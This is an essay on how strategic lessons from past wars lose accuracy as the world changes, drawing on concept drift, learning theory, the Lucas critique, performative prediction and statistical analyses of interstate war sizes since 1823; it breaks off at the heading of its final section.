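# How long the lessons of strategic history last when the world changes

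## How change in the world can make past strategy a poor guide

Strategic history is the record of wars, crises, alliances and power struggles within states, and the conclusions that commanders, governments and scholars have drawn from it. Staff colleges teach from this record, political scientists code it into datasets to look for patterns, and companies now train AI systems on text that includes a lot of it. All of these uses rest on the assumption that the next case will be similar enough to earlier ones for their outcomes to be informative.

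Past play remains a good guide in board games such as chess and Go because the rules don't change. The AI systems that came to beat the best human players learned under those fixed rules, with practically unlimited practice. Nobody can practise real-world strategy that way. Major wars are rare, nobody can rerun one with a different opening move, and weapons, states and institutions differ from one war to the next. Statisticians call a process nonstationary when the rules or odds behind its events change over time. If strategy is nonstationary, its lessons have a shelf life, a period during which they stay accurate enough to act on, and it matters a good deal whether that period is five years or five hundred.

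### What a strategic lesson claims

A strategic lesson is a claim, drawn from past episodes, that an action tends to bring a certain result under certain conditions. "Alliances provoke conflict", for example, is shorthand for the claim that signing a defence pact (the action) tends to bring more confrontations (the result) among states with certain weapons, rivals and trading ties (the conditions). People who pass the lesson on usually keep the action and the result but drop the conditions. Often they never knew the lesson depended on them, because a circumstance present in every recorded case is easy to overlook.

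The link between alliances and conflict, for example, changed after 1945. The political scientists Michael Kenwick, John Vasquez and Matthew Powers examined the defensive alliances that states formed between 1816 and 2000. According to Chicago Policy Review's summary of their results, *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?*, new alliances before 1945 were associated with more wars and more militarised disputes (threats or uses of force short of war). After 1945, new alliances were associated with fewer new disputes, but not fewer wars. An adviser who warned in 1939 that alliances tend to come with more disputes would have read the record correctly, but the same warning about disputes would have been wrong in 1960.

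It is harder to say which condition had changed. Nuclear weapons are the obvious candidate, but *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* reports that after 1950 the rate of wars between states fell more than tenfold while trade grew at an unprecedented pace and alliances became denser and more stable. These changes came at roughly the same time, so timing alone cannot identify the cause. Kenwick and his colleagues also do not claim that alliances caused the disputes, since states that expect trouble are the most likely to seek allies. Leeds and Johnson, in *Theory, data, and deterrence*, reject the finding. They maintain that defence pacts do deter and that their critics' research design is unsuited to testing deterrence. The case is therefore better used to illustrate how a lesson can expire than to judge the effect of alliances.

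### Four kinds of change

Machine learning researchers have a notation for this problem. Let X stand for the features of a situation and y for its result. P(X) is how often each kind of situation comes up, and P(y|X) is how likely each result is given the situation. A strategic lesson is a claim about P(y|X), where X includes the action taken.

In covariate shift, the mix of situations changes but the same situation still leads to the same results. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business that uses socio-economic facts to make predictions about its customers while its customer base changes. The paper calls the shift "pure" only when P(X), the mix of situations, changes and P(y|X), the probability of each result in a given situation, does not. In a hypothetical strategic example, one territorial dispute in ten ends in war, compared with one trade dispute in a hundred.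 If the two kinds are equally common, 5.5% of all disputes end in war. If trade disputes grow to nine-tenths of the total, the figure falls to 1.9%, but a government with a contested border still faces the same one-in-ten risk.

Concept drift occurs when the same situation starts to lead to different results. If the mix of disputes is even again, but only one territorial dispute in fifty ends in war, the overall rate falls from 5.5% to 1.5%. An analyst who sees only that the rate has fallen below 2% cannot tell this world from the previous one, although the risk to the government with the contested border differs fivefold between them. There may be a real case in *Assessing the Steps to War* (2005). Senese and Vasquez expected the odds of war to keep climbing as states with territorial disputes took further steps, such as repeated confrontations. They instead found a curve for 1946–92, with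 states beginning to ritualise their behaviour at levels short of war after a large number of disputes.

Concept drift can be gradual or sudden (*A Scalable Approach to Covariate and Concept Drift Management*, 2024). A sudden change that lasts is a structural break. Definitions of concept drift vary, and *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses the term for any change in the joint distribution of situations and results, including covariate shift. The narrower sense, which covers only changes in P(y|X), is more useful for strategy because a lesson becomes false only when the probability of a result in a given situation changes.

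*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes concept shift, a change in the relationship between situations and results, as the hardest type of change for any method that generalises from examples, since no method can withstand arbitrary changes in that relationship. The remedy is to learn again, possibly from new cases with known outcomes. Strategists may have to wait for another war to get such cases, while a spam filter can collect thousands in a day.

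Some apparent concept drift may come from an incomplete description of the situation. *Learning under Concept Drift* mentions hidden variables, which nobody can measure directly, as a possible cause. If an analyst describes a rivalry only by its number of past disputes, the arrival of nuclear weapons looks like a change in what disputes lead to. Once the description includes whether both sides have nuclear weapons, the old odds may still be sound for the old rivalries, and the record contains no rivalry like the new one.

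The third kind of change introduces actions or actors that no earlier case contained, so the past provides no odds for the new situation. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz illustrated this with gunpowder in *On War*, the treatise he was working on in the 1820s. Anyone can understand without experience that a fast iron ball smashes what it hits, but only experience could teach what firearms did to armies, and above all to their morale. Early firearms did little material damage compared with those of his own day, but he thought they had a much greater effect on morale, which someone reasoning from the physics alone would hardly have guessed.

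The fourth kind is endogenous change, a form of concept drift that the actors cause themselves when opponents learn a lesson and counter it. The military theorist Edward Luttwak (2002), in *Strategy*, makes it central to what he calls the paradoxical logic of strategy. A business with a good product can usually earn more by doing more of the same, but a state that keeps applying a winning formula will reach what Luttwak, following Clausewitz, calls a culminating point. After that it will fail, because its victories make neutral states worry that they are next and its defeated enemies find new allies. Weapons also provoke reactions. Luttwak says that if somebody invented an unbeatable antitank weapon, tanks would disappear, leaving the weapon without targets. More ordinary inventions meet countermeasures, then counter-countermeasures, so on his account, as Defense.info's *The Logic of War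 and Peace* summarises it, a technical advantage lasts only a short time.

Past success can be a poor guide because opponents learn from it too. An army that has twice surprised its enemy by crossing mountains the enemy thought impassable should expect to find the passes guarded the third time. Clausewitz observed that when a method works, nations copy one another until it becomes fashionable, and theory then adopts it by appealing to experience in general terms, without really verifying it. Textbooks may therefore recommend a method most highly when opponents have had the most practice against it.

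Luttwak's critics think he overstates this. Echevarria (2010), in *Preparing for One War and Getting Another?*, a monograph for the US Army War College, argues that the paradoxes are ordinary cause and effect, since states predictably react to a neighbour's run of victories and an army predictably suffers if it outruns its supplies. That may be right logically, but a predictable counter-move can defeat a method just as thoroughly as a paradoxical one. His more important objection is that opponents also find change difficult, because established cultures, domestic interests and other rivals hold them back. He cites al-Qaeda and the Colombian guerrilla movement FARC as groups that shifted their targets and priorities over the years without fundamentally changing their methods. If he is right, adversaries will quickly make some lessons less useful but leave others intact for decades, and only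 evidence about particular adversaries can show which lessons will last.

### Too few cases, and cases that no longer apply

Sceptics about the lessons of history often conflate the complaint that there are too few cases with the complaint that the cases no longer apply. Adding more historical cases solves only the first problem.

Suppose a certain kind of crisis used to end in war 10% of the time. An estimate based on 20 past crises has a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points, which makes it almost useless. With 2,000 crises, the error falls below 1 point. But if the chance of war has since dropped to 2%, an analyst with 2,000 old cases will still estimate about 10%, and is worse off in one respect than an analyst with 20 because they will be much more confident in the outdated figure.

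Clausewitz had two separate complaints about drawing lessons from past wars. The first was that piling up thinly described battles proves nothing. For every dozen armies that lost after attacking in separate converging columns, he could name a dozen that had won the same way, and he thought one thoroughly analysed case more instructive than ten superficial ones. The second was that only wars since that of the Austrian Succession, which began in 1740, were still considerably similar to those of his own time, at least in armament. By that standard, a war remained a useful guide for less than a century. Older wars had both problems, since methods had changed and many of the details had been lost.

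The military historian Clifford Rogers takes the opposite side. He recommends that officers study pre-modern warfare because a larger and more varied set of cases supports more reliable generalisation, and because it guards against the assumption that the next war will resemble the last one. The disagreement reflects a trade-off, since going further back adds more cases, but those cases are less like the present.

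Forecasters face the same trade-off when they choose a reference class, the set of past cases they treat as similar enough to a new case to estimate its odds. How often an outcome occurred in that set is its base rate. For a new confrontation between two nuclear-armed states, the reference class might be all disputes since 1816, all since 1945, or only those between nuclear powers. Each choice can yield a different base rate, and the narrowest class seems the most apt but has the fewest cases. Much of the dispute over whether alliances deter or provoke is about which cases to count. *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* uses a formal model to argue that both camps had included cases that did not belong in the analysis. Its re-analysis of both camps' data finds suggestive evidence that alliances deter when the two sides have a recent history of conflict or alliances, and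 provoke only when they have neither. If so, the lesson about alliances needed its conditions stated more precisely.

An out-of-sample test checks a model on cases that nobody used to build it, which guards against a model that merely fits the accidents of its own data. The choice of test cases matters a great deal. A model built on a random half of the disputes from 1816 to 1945 may easily pass a test on the other half and still fail in 1960, because both halves come from the same world. Only a test on a later period can help show how long the model stays accurate. For AI systems that have read much of the written record, that period has to come after the training cutoff, the date their training data end, because an accurate "forecast" of an earlier event may be only recall.

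### The case for continuity

A long tradition in military thought, going back to Clausewitz, holds that the most valuable strategic knowledge never goes out of date. Beyond the Horizon explains that Clausewitz gave war an objective nature, common to all wars in all periods, and a subjective one. Military writers now usually call these war's lasting nature and its changing character. Clausewitz therefore doubted the lessons of old wars only on matters of detail and where the method of fighting had changed. He still recommended studying the Second Punic War, in which the Romans attacked Carthage's possessions in Spain and Africa while Hannibal remained in Italy, because the general relations of the states and armies were well enough known for modern readers to learn from.

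The British-American strategist Colin Gray (2019), in *Why Strategy is Different*, defends the idea in its modern form. He argues that strategy always requires a balance among political ends, strategic ways and mostly military means, and he calls the authority of that formula "eternal and universal". The details can change without changing the activity itself. Gray uses both the Norman conquest of England in 1066 and Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 to argue that the consequences of strategic error unfold slowly and are very hard to reverse. Even Luttwak partly agrees. He says that the underlying phenomena of war need no updating and that a good book on strategy could use only eighteenth-century weapons as its examples. This is consistent with his view that every winning method provokes a counter, because he expects that lesson to last.

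Air University's *The Future of Strategy*, a review of Gray's work, objects that calling war a violent, political contest of wills describes it without explaining it. Such a description can stay true forever without showing which actions bring which results. Gray could fairly answer that he never promised to give the odds that an action will succeed. He denies that strategy is a science and says theory should help people think clearly. He also says that the relation among ends, ways and means holds only as a general category and remains subject to practical experience.

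So the two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Clausewitz himself wrote that the more specific a question is, the less the distant past can help answer it. The two sides still disagree about how specific a lesson can be before it starts to date, and many of the decisions governments face are quite specific. Knowing that ends, ways and means must balance would not have helped a government in 1960 predict whether a new pact would bring it more disputes or fewer.

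## What learning theory says about data from a changing world

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how accurate a rule can be when a person or program works it out from a limited number of examples. Its standard results assume that new cases come from the same process as the old ones, in which case more data always helps. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also studied processes that change while the data accumulate. Their results confirm that more data cannot make up for change, and indicate roughly how much of the past is worth using.

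### How far back to look when change is gradual

Suppose an army wants to know how often a tactic works. The true success rate drifts by an amount d with each episode, always in the same direction, and the army estimates today's rate by averaging the last n episodes. Its estimate can be wrong for two reasons. The sample may be a lucky or unlucky one, which adds about s²/n to the squared error, where s² measures how much single outcomes vary (0.25 for a tactic that works about half the time). The sample is also out of date. Its episodes are on average about n/2 episodes old, so the estimate lags the true rate by about dn/2, which adds d²n²/4. The squared error is therefore about

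s²/n + d²n²/4

A longer window (a larger n) reduces the error due to luck but increases the error due to drift. The total error is smallest at n = (2s²/d²)^(1/3). If the rate drifts by one percentage point per episode (d = 0.01), the best window is about 17 episodes and the typical error is about 15 points. If it drifts by a tenth of a point (d = 0.001), the best window is about 79 episodes and the typical error is about 7 points.

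| Episodes in the window | Typical error, drift of 1 point per episode | Typical error, drift of 0.1 point per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.5 points | 22.4 points |
| 17 | 14.8 points | 12.2 points |
| 50 | 26.0 points | 7.5 points |
| 79 | 39.9 points | 6.9 points |

At the faster drift, an army that studies the last 50 episodes does worse than one that studies only the last five. Cutting the drift to a tenth only about halves the error, because the error shrinks with the cube root of the drift.

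Averaging works less well when the rate drifts steadily in one direction than when it moves up and down at random. If the rate moved in random steps of about one point, the changes would partly cancel out. The best window would grow to about 87 episodes, and the typical error would fall to about 8 points. So the army needs to know the pattern of the drift as well as its speed.

The same trade-off applies to rules much more complicated than a single success rate. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, call the two parts statistical error and drift error. They cite an earlier result that, for yes-or-no predictions about a process that changes by at most Δ per step, the achievable error is proportional to (νΔ)^(1/3). Here ν measures how many different patterns the candidate rules could fit. No method can do substantially better in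 the worst case.

A lesson is safer when it states the conditions under which it holds, but each condition adds complexity, which is the ν in that formula, and a more complex rule takes more cases to learn. When the world is drifting, those extra cases have to come from further back in time. A family of rules with eight times the complexity has roughly twice the error.

Earlier methods also required the user to know a limit on the drift in advance, which nobody does in practice. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm doesn't need one. It starts with the most recent observation and keeps doubling the window. At each step it compares the pattern in the last r observations with the pattern in the last 2r, and it stops when the two differ by more than chance would explain. Its error is provably within a constant factor of what the best window could guarantee. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting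 Discrete Distributions* (2024) uses a similar method to estimate how often each of several outcomes occurs, and can give a tighter guarantee by estimating the statistical error from the data.

These algorithms are much better suited to streams of data than to wars. With the constants from Mazzetto and Upfal's proof, an algorithm tracking a tactic's success rate would not stop until its windows held several hundred episodes, even if the tactic went from never working to always working. A practitioner would choose less cautious constants, but with a few dozen cases it is still hard to tell moderate drift from a run of luck. The proofs also assume that observations are independent, whereas the outcome of one war often shapes the next.

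Instead of averaging the last n episodes, the army can fit a straight line to them and read off its value for today. A steady drift then no longer biases the estimate, so the window can be longer. But luck causes about four times as much squared error at the end of a fitted line as in an average of the same episodes (4s²/n instead of s²/n). If the drift is one point per episode, the line needs about 45 episodes to match the accuracy of the best average, which uses 17. If the drift is a tenth of a point, the line needs more than 200 to match the best average for that rate.

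Modelling the trend therefore helps only if the record is long and the trend has kept its shape throughout. No trend in a success rate can keep its shape forever, since a rate that rises by one percentage point per episode would reach 100% within a hundred episodes. If opponents find a counter to the tactic, the fitted trend will keep predicting improvement while the success rate falls.

### When the change is sudden

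Suppose the success rate was constant for a long time, jumped once, and has stayed at its new level for five episodes. An average of those five has a typical error of √(0.25/5), or about 22 percentage points. A very large old record has almost no error from luck, so its error is about the size of the jump. The old record alone therefore estimates the current rate better than the five new episodes alone if the jump was under about 22 points.

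A weighted blend of the two would do better than either, but the right weights depend on the size of the jump, and five episodes are too few to estimate that size well. Suppose the tactic used to work 70% of the time and has worked twice in the last five attempts. Even if nothing had changed, a result that bad or worse would occur about one time in six.

The old record loses its advantage as new episodes arrive, and it does so faster after a bigger jump. After a jump of 10 points, about 25 new episodes alone are enough to give a better estimate than the old record. After a jump of 40 points, two are enough. Until new episodes arrive, however, nothing in the data reveals the jump, because the old record is the same whether the rate is still 70% or fell to 20% this morning. This is one way a conflict model can lose accuracy without any warning in the data its builders used.

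Economists face a similar choice when they fit a forecasting equation to a series with a structural break. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that keeping some data from before the break can improve forecasts, although the standard practice is to discard all of it. Pre-break data bias the forecast but make it less erratic. Keeping them is more likely to help when the break was small, when few observations have accumulated since, or when outcomes became noisier after the break. In the noisier case, each new observation is less informative, so the old ones are relatively more useful. If the break was large, or the old period was much noisier than the new one, discarding the old data is better.

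Pesaran and Timmermann make two assumptions to get their results. They assume that the explanatory variables are independent of the random shocks to the outcome, which they call unlikely to hold in practice. They also assume that no further break happens in the period being forecast. Without that second assumption, they point out, the forecaster would have to consider how the process might look after the next break. A forecaster could try to learn that from past breaks, but major breaks in strategic affairs are even rarer than major wars.

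Because the timing and size of breaks are usually hard to estimate well, Pesaran and Timmermann suggest testing windows of different lengths on recent cases, or combining the forecasts from several windows. *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* adds that the sample since a break is typically much smaller than the full sample, so formulas that are reliable for large samples may not be accurate. Even a dataset of thousands of disputes can therefore contain too few since the last break for these formulas to be reliable.

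### Learning in one era and predicting in another

The army example involved a single success rate. In most uses of history the rule depends on the situation, for instance "a dispute with these features will probably escalate", and the question is how well a rule from one era will do in another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied the general form of this problem. They were thinking of cases such as a spam filter that has learned from one group's email and has to work for a new user. If one reads their "source" as the old era and their "target" as the new one, their main result is roughly

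error in the new era ≤ error in the old era + ½ × divergence + λ

plus an allowance for the limited number of cases used to measure the divergence.

The divergence measures how much the mix of situations has changed, counting only changes that could affect the kind of rule being considered. Analysts can approximate it by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. The better the classifier separates them, the larger the divergence. This doesn't require data on outcomes, so an analyst could compare today's disputes with those of the 1930s before any of today's had ended.

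The remaining term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single rule can achieve across the two eras. Suppose border disputes used to lead to war and now lead to ritual standoffs. If a rule has no information that distinguishes the eras, it can't be right about both, so λ is large. Estimating λ requires outcomes from the new era, and Ben-David and colleagues note that anyone with enough of those to estimate it accurately would not need the old data.

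More old data does not reduce λ or the divergence. *Lecture 2*, a set of teaching notes (Tian, 2024), splits the extra error of a rule learned only from old cases into three parts. The first comes from learning from a limited sample and shrinks as the old sample grows. The other two, which Tian labels covariate shift and posterior drift (concept drift, in the narrow sense), do not depend on the sample size.

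These formulas give upper limits on error, so an old rule may do much better than they guarantee. Ben-David and colleagues tested their ideas on Amazon reviews of five types of product, with 1,600 labelled reviews for each. A program judged whether clothing reviews were positive or negative after learning from a few clothing reviews and many reviews of other products. Reviews of less similar products led to more errors. The mix of clothing and other reviews that minimised the theoretical limit also gave low error in practice.

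The authors could ignore λ in that experiment because words of praise mean much the same for a jacket as for a kettle, but strategists can't assume that a mobilisation or an alliance means the same thing in every era. The authors also say they had far too little data for the ceiling to give meaningful numbers. With data on only a few hundred wars, the formula is useful mainly as a list of possible sources of error.

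The theory gives some support for continuing to use old cases, though. The ceiling implies that a learner should ignore old data entirely only once the number of new cases passes a threshold. For values chosen to resemble the review experiment, the threshold was about 3,130 new cases, beyond which even an infinite supply of old ones did more harm than good. Simpler rules have lower thresholds, but strategists rarely have many new cases of anything, so they will often be below it.

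Ben-David and colleagues also show that a weighted mixture of several old sources can resemble the new situation better than any single source does, which is a point in favour of Clifford Rogers's advice to study pre-modern wars. But the mixture only helps if some rule works reasonably well for both the mixture and the new era.

### Predictions that change what they predict

So far, the success rate has drifted only for outside reasons, and the army's use of its estimate has not affected it. In strategy, using a tactic usually does change its success rate, because opponents learn to counter one they meet often. Each use adds an episode to the record and may also make the earlier episodes less relevant.

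The classic account of this problem is Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), which criticised the use of statistical models of the economy to compare government policies. Its best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be lower when inflation is higher. Many economists took the curve to mean that a government could lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation.

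Lucas built a simple model in which that reading fails. Producers see the price of their own product rise but can't tell whether demand for it has increased or all prices are going up, so they attribute part of the rise to demand and produce more. Only unexpected inflation has this effect, so output depends on the gap between actual and expected prices. While average inflation is steady, the data show a stable link between inflation and output, and more data from the same period would make the link look more certain. If the government permanently raises inflation, producers come to expect it and the extra output disappears. If the government makes prices more erratic, producers also respond less to any given price rise.

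Suppose a state's record shows that sudden troop movements tend to win concessions, because its rival takes them as a sign of unusual resolve. If the state starts using them routinely, the rival will learn to discount them.

Lucas also pointed out that economic forecasters were already behaving as if the relationships in their models drifted. They ignored data from before 1947, although more observations should always have improved their models if those relationships were fixed. They also refitted their equations often and adjusted them to correct for recent errors. These practices produced good short-term forecasts, but Lucas argued that short-term accuracy was no evidence that a model could predict the effects of a new policy. A forecaster can track a drifting relationship from quarter to quarter without knowing why it drifts.

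Policymakers also couldn't count on people adapting slowly. In Lucas's example, the government announces that a tax surcharge is temporary. People who base their spending on long-run income will hardly cut back, so the share of after-tax income they spend jumps immediately.

He thought people's reactions to a policy change were easier to predict when the government made the change through rules that everyone discussed and understood, and practically impossible to predict after a series of unannounced decisions. This is a problem for military strategy, which often depends on secrecy and surprise. By the same reasoning, the effects of a published treaty limit should be easier to predict than those of a covert campaign.

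The Lucas critique shows that a policy can destroy the relationship it relies on, but not how often or how badly this happens. Lucas acknowledged that some drift has other causes, such as technological change. Keynesian economists tested for the effect and generally concluded that it did not explain why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s.

Computer scientists have since studied the same feedback in machine learning. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) credits Perdomo and colleagues (2020) with formalising what they called performative prediction, in which decisions based on a prediction change the outcomes it was meant to predict. They defined a prediction as performatively stable if it matches the outcomes that follow when people act on it. The 2026 paper also notes that the Black-Scholes-Merton formula for pricing options became more accurate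 as traders began to use it.

A stable prediction can still be undesirable. Suppose a government mobilises whenever its analysts put the chance of a rival's attack above 50%. Mobilising alarms the rival and raises the chance of attack from 10% to 80%. Forecasts of 10% and 80% would therefore both prove accurate. A government that starts with the higher forecast will keep collecting evidence that it was right, but none about the safer option of not mobilising.

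A forecast can also make itself wrong. Suppose a forecast of an 80% risk of attack prompts a mobilisation that cuts the risk to 10%, while a forecast of 10% leads to complacency that raises it to 80%. Neither forecast is accurate once people act on it, and an analyst whose warning worked will look as if they had raised a false alarm.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) formalizes the warning about accurate forecasts. Forecasters can find predictors that rigorously predict social outcomes even while influencing them. But a predictor can pass demanding tests of calibration (whether events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time) and still have the highest possible performative risk, which is the average loss on the outcomes that follow from its use.

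*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats using a predictive model as a causal intervention. On that view, the model's users need to know what their own forecasts will cause, and records from before anyone used the model don't show that.

### What causal knowledge can carry across

Still, people who know why a tactic worked can sometimes predict how a change will affect it. Suppose night attacks have succeeded 66% of the time. A staff officer knows that they work through concealment, and that they succeed 70% of the time when the defenders don't see the attackers and 30% when they do. In the past, attackers went unseen nine times in ten. If tests show that new night-vision equipment will cut this to two in ten, the officer can calculate a new success rate of 38% (0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30%) before anyone uses the equipment in battle.

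A colleague with only the overall record would still expect 66%. The officer makes up for the lack of new episodes with knowledge from another source, equipment tests. The calculation is right only if the equipment affects nothing except concealment, and if concealment causes the whole difference between the 70% and 30% figures. If commanders had attacked by stealth mainly when the defenders were weak, that weakness would explain part of the difference.

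In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a general link between causal knowledge and coping with change. They represent the world as a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects, plus probabilities for each effect given its causes. An agent chooses an action to get the best expected result. Changes are interventions on the variables, such as fixing one at a certain value or adding noise to it.

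Their central theorem concerns an agent that makes the best choice after every such intervention and every mixture of them. For almost all decision problems in which change can affect the best choice, that agent's choices are enough to reconstruct the full causal model of everything that influences the result. If the agent falls slightly short of the best choices, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

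The proof uses the agent's choices to work out the probabilities that connect each variable to its causes. It takes two altered versions of the world in which different actions are best, then mixes them in varying proportions. The proportion at which the agent switches actions shows how much better one action is than the other. Enough of these switching points determine the probabilities. Richens and Everitt also tested the method in simulation, on 1,000 randomly generated worlds with two hidden variables each, but not on a real decision-maker.

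They also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can make near-optimal choices after such interventions, and its losses grow only in proportion to the model's error. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received some treatment. A doctor who understands how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms can make good decisions there without first experimenting on the patients.

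An agent may still fail to acquire a causal model, however much history it reads. Richens and Everitt say that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. Even unlimited observations of two correlated variables do not in general show which one causes the other, and the record of alliances and disputes has this problem. The theorem applies to agents that already cope well with change, and it doesn't show how to produce such an agent from old cases.

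The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what has changed. Coping with an unknown change is harder, so this assumption strengthens the claim that causal knowledge is necessary. But it also makes the theorem less reassuring for strategists, who often learn that an enemy's methods have changed by losing to them.

The result also assumes that the agent's decision does not alter the environment it is trying to judge. This excludes the cases that worried Lucas, in which opponents respond to the policy. Richens and Everitt made the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs, so they expect that the result can be extended. A later paper, listed in the references of *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), claims such an extension in its title, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

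An extension of that kind would still not solve the problem of new variables. Richens and Everitt's interventions can set the variables already in the model to any combination of values, but they cannot add a variable. In Clausewitz's example of gunpowder, a commander who understood pikes and bows could have predicted some of what firearms would do by treating them as a change in range or striking power, but not their effect on morale. Causal knowledge lets a strategist predict the part of an innovation's effect that runs through familiar variables, but the rest has to be learned from experience of the innovation itself. The same would apply to any new variables that advanced AI brings into strategy.

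## Two centuries of wars between states: has the pattern changed?

Wars between states are a good test of how long strategic lessons last, because scholars have counted them more carefully than most other strategic events. The standard list comes from the Correlates of War, an academic project that records conflicts and the conditions around them. It contains 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Over that time wars may have become rarer or smaller, which would make the old base rates misleading. The same conditions may also have stopped leading to conflict, which would make the old lessons false. Statisticians have mostly studied the number and size of wars, while political scientists have looked for changes in their causes.

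### The case that nothing has changed

No war since 1945 has come close to the 16.6 million battle deaths that the list records for the Second World War. The historian John Lewis Gaddis named this period the "long peace" in 1986, and scholars have argued since then about whether it reflects a lasting change or a run of luck.

The case for luck goes back to Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist who studied wars from 1820 to 1945. He claimed that new wars start at random, with the same chance every year, and that their sizes follow a fixed mathematical pattern called a power law. Together these claims form a stationary model, meaning that the rules that generate wars never change. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested both claims on the 95 wars with modern methods and could not reject either. A new war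 began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between wars looked like those of a random process with a constant rate.

The power law makes it hard to see a trend in the size of wars. The median interstate war in the list had about 7,900 battle deaths, and the Second World War had more than 2,000 times as many. Clauset found that among wars with at least 7,061 deaths, the probability of a war of size x is roughly proportional to x^(−1.53), so each tenfold increase in minimum size makes wars only about 3.4 times as rare. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when extreme cases thin out this slowly.

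Clauset illustrates the problem by imagining that Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now. About 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who walked past them in random order would see long runs of tiny people and, before reaching a giant, might conclude that Americans were shrinking. A few relatively peaceful decades after 1945 could mislead in the same way.

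Clauset defined a large war as one in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen large wars began in 1823–1939, but only five in 1940–2003. To test how easily chance could produce such a lull, he simulated many alternative histories, keeping the real starting dates of all 95 wars but giving each war a size drawn at random from the historical list. In 62% of the simulations, there was a lull at least as long with five or fewer large wars. About 11% contained a period as violent as 1914–39, when ten large wars began.

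Clauset also estimated that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about 100 years beyond 2003 to count as statistically significant evidence of change. If there were no large wars after 2003, that date would come only a few decades sooner, and the war in Ukraine has already far exceeded the threshold for a large war. If the model is right, the chance of another war at least as deadly as the Second World War is about 43% per century.

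Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb reached a similar conclusion from a much longer record. They applied methods designed for extreme events to an unpublished dataset that runs from 60 CE to 2015 and found no evidence of change in the timing or size of wars, according to *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019). Death tolls in such a long record are less reliable, though. Even for the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China, estimates of total deaths differ by at least a factor of ten.

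### Why these tests could easily miss a change

Failing to detect a change is good evidence that there was none only if the test would probably have detected one. Clauset acknowledges that his tests have little chance of detecting a real change (low statistical power), because there are only 95 wars and their sizes vary so much.

A simple calculation using Clauset's counts shows that if the true rate of large wars had halved in 1940, a standard test given the right date would detect the change only about a third of the time. It would detect a fall of four-fifths about three-quarters of the time. The data therefore count against a dramatic change, as Clauset says, but they give little reason to rule out a halving of the risk, which any government would want to know about.

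The 62% figure is the chance that such a lull would turn up somewhere in 181 years, not in 1940–2003 specifically. If each of the 24 large wars had been equally likely to begin in any of the 181 years, there would be about a 10% chance of five or fewer beginning in 1940–2003. This suggests a change more strongly, but it doesn't meet the usual 5% standard. It also overstates the evidence for a change, because people picked out those years after noticing that they were peaceful.

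The choice of baseline matters just as much. Nine of the 19 earlier large wars began before 1914, about one every ten years. From 1914 to 1939 there was one every two or three years, and after 1939 there was one about every 13 years. By this count the long peace looks a lot like the nineteenth century, and 1914 to 1939 is the exception. A strategist who learned the odds of war from that period would have overestimated them for most of the past two centuries, even if nothing permanent changed in 1945.

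### The case that wars became smaller

Other statisticians have found a change in the same 95 wars. Cunen and Hjort (2020), in *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources*, summarise their analysis with Nygård. They fitted a curve with three adjustable numbers to the sizes of wars and allowed all three to change at an unknown date. Their best estimate of the date was 1950, the year the Korean War began. After the break the median war was smaller and the tail was lighter, so very large wars were rarer relative to small ones.

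The two results are less contradictory than they look. Clauset's simulations counted large wars, while Cunen and Hjort's curve used the sizes of all 95 wars, so it could detect a fall in the size of ordinary wars that barely affects the count of large ones. The date of the break is also uncertain. The analysis found 1939 and 1965 likely as well, and a break in 1939 would put the Second World War in the more peaceful period.

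Cunen and Hjort tried to date the change more precisely by adding a second source, the frequency of the word "anti-war" in Google's collection of scanned books. On its own, the word's frequency suggested a change in 1962, with 1927 and 1971 also plausible. Adding it to the battle deaths moved the best estimate from 1950 to 1965. Combining the two sources makes sense only if one underlying change affected both the deadliness of wars and the vocabulary of books, which they call a strong assumption. They warn that weak data of this kind can simply add noise to good data.

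Fagan and colleagues used a changepoint method that can find more than one break and doesn't assume that war sizes follow a particular formula. It divides a series into segments and adds a break only if this improves the description of the data enough to justify the extra complexity. They first tested many such methods on artificial heavy-tailed data with 600 cases and one genuine break in the middle. Most of the methods did not find exactly one break, and many produced more than ten false ones. Even with the best method, only about a third of the detected breaks were within eight cases of the true one.

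They therefore ran two versions of the method on the real data and had most confidence in breaks that both versions found. The combined Correlates of War data had breaks just before the First World War and just after the Second. Across all their datasets and ways of presenting the data, the breaks clustered around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994. The method found no breaks in the data on wars between non-state groups, which suggests that the breaks it found elsewhere are not just a product of the technique.

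Most of these findings come from data that combine wars between states with civil wars and other kinds, so they do not directly rebut Clauset. The Correlates of War data since 1946 include 38 interstate wars, averaging about 93,000 battle deaths, and 191 civil wars, averaging about 21,000. If civil wars make up a growing share of the total, the typical war gets smaller even if neither kind has changed. That would be covariate shift, and it would give no reassurance to a general preparing for a war between states. Fagan and colleagues also analysed the kinds of war separately, and the 1994 break held up best across the different sets of data.

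### Deaths per war or deaths per person

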